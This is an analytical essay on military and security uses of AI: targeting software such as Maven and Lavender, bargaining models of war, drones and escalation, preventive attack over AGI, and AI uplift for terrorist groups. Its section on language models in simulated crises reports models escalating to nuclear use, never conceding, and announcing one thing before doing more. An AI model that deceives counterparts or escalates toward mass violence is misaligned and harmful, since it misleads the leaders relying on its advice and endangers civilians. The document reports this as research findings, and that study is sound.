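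In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. According to Hindustan Times, it reached the same conclusion about a strike that hit a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd, killing 22 people. The mission wrote that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

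### Why reviewers miss a machine's mistakes

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges of a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59 percent of the time, while students without a computer noticed the same problems 97 percent of the time. Those with the computer seem to have assumed that no alert meant no problem, much like the people at Central Command who expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence.

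Adding reviewers helps little if they all rely on the same record, because an error in it can mislead all of them. A lawyer can assess whether it is lawful to bomb a naval headquarters, but that assessment doesn't help if the record is wrong and the building is a school.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis thinks AI that merely copies existing military tasks will speed up these errors. Lawfare makes a similar point about bad data, but argues that the US military already has the tools to prevent such errors and lacks only the institutional commitment.

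People can also make mistakes by disregarding a machine. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had recorded the plane climbing, but crew members, thinking they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. Advice to trust machines less would not have helped them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, which is much harder to teach than trust or suspicion.

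### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The shortest reported review times come from Gaza, which Israel invaded after Hamas and other groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the army's targeting software in two investigations for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

*"A mass assassination factory"*, from November 2023, is partly about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During a short war in 2021, he said, the new machine produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them.

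*"Lavender"*, from April 2024, is about a system that marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for those characteristics in almost everyone in Gaza. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

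About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home. The officers said the army often bombed the house then, and that in the early weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders, it accepted more than 100.

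If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Gaza had a population of about 2.2 million, so Lavender would still have cleared 99.8 percent of the innocent. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about five working weeks. The true error rate could be higher, because it depends on who counts as a member. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

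The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians each time. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

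Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the military's records. Abraham's six sources were anonymous, but they had direct experience and gave broadly consistent accounts. They described what they did, while much of the military's reply concerned what its rules require, so both could be accurate if officers under pressure ignored the rules.

On the officers' account, so many civilians died mainly because people, not Lavender, decided that it was acceptable to kill 15 or 20 civilians to hit one junior fighter. A perfectly accurate list would have led to the same bombed houses. But the software made that decision far more deadly. When analysts needed days to find each target, a permissive rule applied to a few dozen senior men. With a list of 37,000, the same rule could apply to everyone at the bottom of the organisation too. This case fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception, because commanders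 made one judgement in advance and machines helped to apply it thousands of times.

### The dispute over genocide

Some critics describe Israel's use of these systems as AI-assisted genocide. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. A high civilian death toll does not prove this intent. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the finding and says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people. South Africa has brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which has not yet given a final judgment.

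Lavender can support either side of the argument over whether the Israeli army intended to kill Palestinians as such. An army with that aim would have had little reason to build a system that tries to pick out the militants among them. Critics answer that the army identified targets hastily, struck men at home with their families, and knew how many others would die.

These facts, if true, would be strong evidence of disregard for civilian life, which can make an attack a war crime. Genocidal intent is harder to prove because the court has required that, when it is inferred from a pattern of conduct, it be the only reasonable inference. The argument for genocide therefore depends more on other evidence, such as statements by Israeli leaders and restrictions on food and medical supplies, than on how the army compiled its lists.

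### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI often argue that better detection spares civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for signs of this in Somalia, where the United States has long attacked the Islamist group al-Shabaab. According to Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military introduced Maven's computer vision at an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

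| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If strikes had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. One would expect a system that finds targets faster to increase the number of strikes. The increase in deaths per strike is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI made attacks more precise.

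Any of several other changes could have raised the death toll without AI. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes and let lower-ranking commanders approve them. Before then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The military also made more use of private contractors. The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so they affected both halves of the comparison.

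The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, Airwars had counted at least 71 civilian deaths since 2007, while the US military admitted to two. Airwars' minimum for just the four years in the table is now 104, so its estimates have grown as it has recorded more. A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon keeps that information secret. Shabibi's comparison doesn't support the claim that early AI protected civilians, but it can't show that AI killed them either.

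A case from Syria shows more clearly how a correct detection can lead to a bad strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

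The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it was often wrong. Manson writes that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Computer vision has improved enormously since then, but a better model would also have detected Barakat's vehicle, and someone would still have had to work out who was in it.

### What human control requires

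People approved the strikes on the school in Minab and on the vehicle near Barisha, and the officers say they approved Lavender's targets too. Human control therefore has to mean more than a person's final approval. Reviewers need enough time to check each target, which implies a limit on how many one person may handle in a shift. They also need evidence that doesn't come from the recommendation, such as the date of the latest image and any remarks by analysts who disagreed.

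Software could supply some of this. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. In Minab, the comparison might have taken seconds. This use of AI would add to human scrutiny instead of replacing it, as long as people don't assume the comparison catches everything.

Reviewers must also be free to reject a proposed target, and their commanders need to know whether the reviews work. Airports test their security staff by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of bags. An army could test its reviewers the same way, by adding schools and clinics to its lists of proposed targets and counting how many they catch. Lewis puts more weight on investigating strikes afterward. An army that doesn't investigate the results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He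 also says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

All of this takes time, and a slower army may lose people because of it. The strength of this objection depends on the target. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but nobody needed to bomb a building in Minab that quickly. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, likewise distinguishes targets that appear during combat from those that planners choose in advance, especially when their own side decides when the war begins.

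International rules may not cover these systems. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

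The definition used in the UN talks covers a single system that both selects and strikes a target. Bot Mutiny notes that Maven would fall outside it, and so would Lavender, because a person approves the target and a separate weapon hits it. An army could fully obey new rules based on this definition while spending 20 seconds reviewing each name on a machine's list. The older laws of war would still require it to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever tools it used. The UN mission said the United States had failed to meet this duty in Minab.

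## How automation could change decisions to go to war and to escalate

The officers who approved targets in Gaza and Iran were fighting wars that political leaders had already started. AI could also affect how leaders judge whether a war is worth fighting in the first place. It could reduce the number of soldiers who die, or lead a government to believe that its rival will soon be too strong to resist. It could also give leaders better advice during a crisis, or leave them less time to think.

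### Why a deal is usually better than a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so if two countries could foresee how a war would end, they would do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this idea to ask why rational leaders ever fight.

Suppose countries A and B both want a piece of land. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take all of it. Fighting would cost A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both expressed as shares of the land's value. On average, A can expect p − cA from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. So both sides prefer a peaceful deal if A's share lies between

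p − cA and p + cB

If p, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.2, any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 is better for both sides than war. Such a range always exists if war is costly, the two sides can divide what they are arguing about, and neither leader likes gambling for its own sake.

Suppose A replaces most of its soldiers with machines, and its cost of war falls to 0.05. The range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.8. A used to prefer half the land to a war, but now it would rather fight. If the two sides always settled in the middle of the range, A's share would rise from 0.6 to 0.675. The lower cost leads A to demand more, but it does not cause a war, because B would still rather give up more land than fight.

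The model compares the losses from fighting with the value of what is in dispute. A country that would never risk soldiers' lives over a fishing ground might therefore threaten to send drones.

### When cheaper war becomes more likely war

Rational leaders go to war only if something stops them from reaching a deal. Fearon thinks the two main obstacles are private information that leaders have reason to lie about and promises they could later break.

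Suppose A does not know how badly a war would hurt B. The harm to B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. B would let A have up to 0.7 of the land if the harm is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if it is 0.3. A can't find out by asking, because B would say 0.1 even if the truth were 0.3. A can demand 0.7, which B will accept either way, or risk demanding 0.9, which B will accept only if the harm is 0.3.

| Cost of war to A | Result for A of demanding 0.7 | Average result for A of demanding 0.9 | A's better choice | Chance of war |
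|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 50% |

Nothing about B has changed, but A now has less to lose if B refuses, so it takes the gamble.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, while B thinks A has a 45 percent chance. If each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.2 of the land's value, A will accept 0.55 of the land and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can still agree. If A's losses fall to 0.05, A will insist on at least 0.7, which is more than B will concede, so there is no deal.

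Automation could make such disagreements more common. Countries can count an enemy's tanks by satellite, but they can't measure the quality of its drone software that way. A country with secret access to an enemy's network can't prove it has that access without giving the enemy a chance to cut it off. Faster targeting could also make leaders too confident. In Iran, the United States found that hitting far more targets did not bring a decisive result.

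Fearon's model treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out wars that leaders are willing to start because other people will suffer the consequences. Soldiers and their families suffer many of those consequences, and their objections can restrain a government. If machines replaced soldiers, fewer families would have a reason to object.

### Public support for using drones

In survey experiments published in 2018, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke gave Americans descriptions of possible military operations and randomly varied details such as whether drones or people would carry out the attack. Participants were more willing to support the use of drones. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites this research alongside studies that found the same preference among presidents and national security officials.

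Participants were randomly assigned a description to read, so the difference in support must come from the descriptions. But people reading about an imaginary operation aren't paying for it or watching it go wrong. Other researchers have found that a war's purpose and prospects of success matter more to the public than casualties. Drones may therefore do more to help a leader start a small operation than to keep a failing war popular.

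About 100 countries now have military drones, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, which describes Erik Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025). Lin-Greenberg argues that drones have made leaders willing to use force in more situations, especially in crises short of war.

### What happens after someone shoots down a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded by bombing supply convoys and Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. He prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off.

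The Turkish incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, since the jet was also a much more powerful weapon. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a set of wargames for national security professionals. In each game an enemy shot down an American aircraft during a crisis, and the players had to plan a response. The games differed only in whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew.

Lin-Greenberg expected the loss of a drone to produce less anger and less desire to weaken the enemy or protect America's reputation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the players did escalate less when they lost a drone. Survey experiments with military officers supported the finding.

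The wargames compared a limited number of group discussions, and the players did not have to face angry voters. The games also tested only how a country reacts to losing a drone. A country whose citizens die in a drone strike has little reason to react more calmly because the drone's pilot was safe. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found therefore depends on attacks in which no people are killed.

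Drones can also make clashes more frequent, even if each one is less dangerous. Lin-Greenberg warns of "moral hazard", meaning that leaders may take more risks because they expect the consequences to be small. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each would turn into a war, clashes would still lead to 50 percent more wars. Nobody has measured either effect.

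The effect on any one crisis can still be valuable. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, which wrecked a summit between the two countries' leaders. Lin-Greenberg thinks that if the plane had been a drone, both governments would probably have kept quiet and the summit would have continued.

### Attacking before a rival's AI gets too strong

A country that expects to become weaker has a different reason to fight. It might get a fair deal today, but its rival will be able to demand more later. The rival can promise not to, but no court or police force can enforce that promise. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way.

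Fearon gives a precise condition for such a preventive war. Suppose A's chance of winning is p₁ this year and will be p₂ from next year on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the value both countries place on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. B does better to attack immediately if

δ·p₂ − p₁ > cB·(1 − δ)²

This time cB measures the one-off cost of war in years of full control over the land.

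Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes permanent control of the land worth ten years of control today. A's chance of winning a war this year is 0.4, and fighting would cause B losses equal to two years of control. If B attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning permanent control, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 years of control.

If A's chance is about to jump to 0.7, A can't offer B as much as B expects from attacking. A could give B all the land this year, which is worth 1, but from next year A could demand so much that B would keep only a tenth of it. Those later years add 0.9, so B's total would be 1.9, less than half of what it expects from attacking. If A's chance rises only to 0.43, B would keep 37 percent of the land in later years, and a generous offer now could bring its total to 4.33, which is enough to prevent an attack.

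Some people expect AI to cause a sudden jump in power, usually through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which a country might attack because of a rival's AI. They conclude that war is unlikely in all three, but that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

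Their conclusion makes sense in Fearon's model. A country with a monopoly would be the one about to decline, because others would eventually catch up. Its AI might also make an attack cheaper and more likely to succeed.

In Burdette and Demelash's framework, leaders deciding whether to attack a rival have to consider four main variables: how power will shift, whether an attack would stop the shift, how much they would lose by attacking, and whether they will have to fight the rival anyway. The risk of an attack is greatest if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research that quotes a later version of the framework, points out that convincing politicians that AI will be enormously powerful could make such an attack more likely.

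There is some evidence that these beliefs matter. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government during an imaginary AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed the first country to get AGI would have a large advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power that much between countries with nuclear weapons. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country with AGI could safely invade a nuclear power only if it could destroy all its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them. It would have to find submarines and mobile launchers among decoys, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could fully test beforehand. The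 opponent could also hide weapons in the sea or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. North Korea's population is 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion.

If Fearon is right, p₂ is not much higher than p₁ where a nuclear power's survival is at stake, so there is little reason for a preventive war. His argument is weaker for places such as Taiwan, because a nuclear power might lose a war over them without losing its own territory. Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than what AGI can do. He adds that China might not want to stop American research, since it could let the Americans lead and then copy them.

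### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which would use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr discuss the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). If one country aggressively sought to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Expecting this response should deter every country from seeking a monopoly.

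Burdette and Demelash's findings make the most extreme part of this threat, war, harder to believe. If leaders would probably not start a war even to stop a rival's AGI, the rival may risk building it anyway. Quiet sabotage demands less of the attacker and is a more credible threat. But it may only delay a project, and the victim may not know whom to blame or what the attacker wants it to stop doing.

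*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious point at which a country should attack a rival's AI project. An army crossing a border is easy to see, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. Rivals would watch each other very closely and might start a war over a misunderstanding. If a country reached superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before its rivals attacked, it might also be able to block the attack.

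Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that countries will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone writes down a doctrine, and that agreeing on what would provoke an attack makes misunderstandings less likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) partly supports their argument. In a simple one-round game, the two sides end up sabotaging each other. When Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, cooperation becomes possible.

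But a doctrine can't remove uncertainty about what a rival's model will be able to do next year. A promise to attack if a rival crosses a clear limit is useful only if both sides can tell when that has happened. Data centres are also exposed to physical attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though Iran was already at war.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making AI projects more resilient and preparing defences against whatever a rival's AI might produce. In Fearon's terms, resilience lowers the gain from attacking, and better defences reduce p₂. A country can do both without judging when its rival has gone too far. But spare data centres and tighter security take money and time from research, and a country that is already far behind may not be able to afford them.

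### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders may also ask AI whether to escalate. Schneider, an expert quoted by Futurism, has heard senior American commanders ask for a tool that could use wargame results to help them in a crisis. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models act.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now very old, so the study is mainly useful as a starting point for later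 work.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose from a list of 30 actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player who had made the choice knew it was an accident.

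In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
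|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war once. The tactical figures may be too high, because Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic attack above using tactical weapons. A model that only made the threat would still count as having passed the tactical level, and in one game Claude described such a threat as staying below nuclear use.

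No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Nuclear threats didn't work very well, since opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

The models also misrepresented what they would do, as Fearon would expect of leaders with private information. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. At higher stakes it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt.

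Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back while they escalated. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where all-out war is 1,000. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a model that seems cautious in an unhurried test could behave very differently under pressure.

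Payne's games had no human players, so nobody knows how people would have played them. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. So the models' behaviour looks unusual, though Pauly's games had different rules.

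The advice a model gives a real leader could differ from these choices. Payne's games always had a winner, and a model that gave up territory moved closer to losing, whereas a president who gives up an island has usually not lost everything. Some of the instructions also encouraged risk, for example by telling the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. And the models were playing leaders, while a real system would advise someone who could ignore it.

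Users can also change a model's behaviour with different instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame and found that they greatly reduced escalation. This is encouraging for a government that wants calm advice, but it also means that a general who favours an attack could probably write instructions that lead a model to recommend one. A president who didn't see those instructions might mistake the recommendation for an independent opinion.

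### When nobody has time to doubt a warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The two countries were on especially bad terms because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

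Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground-based radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov did not have the power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war. But if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had less time to decide and worse information.

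Petrov was right to be suspicious. Surprise attacks, like the plotters in the earlier surveillance example, are so rare that most warnings are false, even from a good system. Suppose a satellite system gives a false warning on one day in a thousand, while a real surprise attack comes on one day in a million. Even if the system never misses a real attack, a warning has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 1 in 2. But in a severe crisis, when a real attack might come on one day in a thousand, the first warning alone would have about a 1 in 2 chance of being true.

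Checking a warning against a second system takes time, because ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. A country that automated its response to the first warning would lose this check. A current language model could probably infer that five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war, but it would have to respond without the radar data.

Some governments might accept this danger because an automatic response makes a threat more believable. If nobody can stop the machine that responds, an enemy can't hope that a frightened president will back down. Payne mentions recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggest automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. Automating the response would also remove the last chance to correct a false alarm.

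There is a good case for using AI earlier, to inform a decision instead of making it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president who receives a warning of a nuclear attack will not have hours to consult a large staff. A well-designed system could quickly compare the possible responses and estimate how many civilians each would kill. Its advice might be worse than what a group of experts could give after a day's thought, but the president wouldn't have time to consult them.

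Better information can also prevent a crisis from becoming that urgent. Drones can watch an enemy's troops for long periods, so a government can see whether an exercise is turning into an invasion. This reduces the uncertainty that leads to war in Fearon's model. Early warning also gives the defender time to prepare, which can deter an attacker.

Whether faster analysis calms a crisis depends on what leaders do with the time it saves. When Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, most of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. After several days of argument he chose a naval blockade. If software had finished the analysis in an hour, he could have spent more of those days looking for a compromise, or he could have ordered the bombing on the first afternoon. If both sides expect an advantage from striking first, each has to worry that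 the other will use the saved time to attack.

American officials say that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should decide whether to use them. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as quoted by Futurism, that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command and communications. A president who has six minutes and one recommendation is formally in control but may have little chance to question that recommendation, like the officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name.

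Governments can give themselves more time to decide whether to launch by making sure their weapons would survive an attack. A country with missiles on hidden submarines doesn't have to launch them on a warning alone, because it can still retaliate after the first explosion. If AI made submarines easier to find, leaders would lose some of that extra time, even if no government ever let a machine launch a missile.

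## Extortion, sabotage and mass killing by small groups

A gang or a terrorist cell has to rely on the few people it trusts, while a government at war can draw on an army, a civil service and millions of taxpayers. Some small groups have still killed many people. Nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers murdered nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995. But attacks on this scale are rare, and they seldom make anyone give in. In a 2006 study of 28 groups that the US government listed as terrorist, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that they had achieved their political aims only 7 percent of the time.

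### Secrecy and skilled labour

Few people want to commit mass murder, so a group that does has few recruits to choose from. It needs skilled workers and someone to organise them, but anyone it brings in may talk to the police, boast to a friend or lose their nerve. Suppose each member has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the plot. Twenty members then have a 36 percent chance of keeping it secret (0.95²⁰), while two members have a 90 percent chance. Software that replaced eighteen of the twenty would therefore make the plot easier to hide, even if it did their work no better. But a company that runs the software can watch for misuse, so using it could also expose the plot.

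Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, had more money, staff and freedom than almost any other terrorist group. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including chemists, doctors and engineers, and most estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars or higher. Its companies could buy laboratory equipment without arousing suspicion. Police were slow to investigate a registered religion, even when neighbours complained of strange fumes. Followers who tried to leave risked imprisonment or murder by the cult.

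The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no recorded deaths. The man in charge had scientific training but little experience of this kind of work, and the bacteria the cult released in 1993 were a harmless strain. Its chemists were more successful, although their factory, meant to make nerve agent in huge quantities, leaked, injured workers and never ran properly. They made smaller amounts in a laboratory, and attacks with this agent killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands.

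Aum also failed to keep its work secret. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces near one of the cult's compounds, and Aum destroyed most of its stock. Its leaders ordered the subway attack because they expected a police raid. The chemists therefore had only days to make a new batch, and it was of poor quality.

Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study, stressed how much hands-on experience had mattered. An expert adviser might have caught some of the scientific mistakes, but knowledge was only one of the things Aum lacked. The adviser could not have mended a leaking factory or given Asahara more time before the raid.

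### Information or hands-on skill?

In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. How much AI would help them depends on whether they mainly lack information or laboratory skill.

Information is easier to test, because researchers can ask a model questions and compare its score with that of experts. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), for example, covers practical problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 got 44 percent right, while specialists answering questions in their own fields got 22 percent.

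A novice may still be unable to use a model's advice, so other researchers watch people work in a laboratory. In December 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised two years of tests by its AI Security Institute in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It reported that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been too hard for them.

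*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports less alarming results from a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those without. The difference is too small to show that either group did better, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

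Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that teams develop the necessary skill by working together for years and can't pass it on through written instructions. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND replied in 2025 that people overrate this obstacle, because much of what experts call tacit skill can be put into words. They have a point, since a model that can discuss a failed experiment is more like a supervisor than a textbook. But someone still has to repeat the experiment, often many times, and obtain the materials without attracting attention. The trial suggests that practical skill was the scarcer input for novices in 2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

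Some AI tools are built specifically for biology, and governments and developers are looking for ways to restrict them. In October 2026 AISI reported that excluding dangerous data when training protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals will be less effective.

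### Why hacking is easier to automate

Breaking into a company's network is nearly all mental work. Hackers look for exposed computers, read documentation, guess what a programmer overlooked, write code and sort through what they find. They need no factory or practice with laboratory equipment, and they usually learn at once whether an attempt has succeeded. An extortionist then has to decide how much to demand and what to threaten, which is also mental work.

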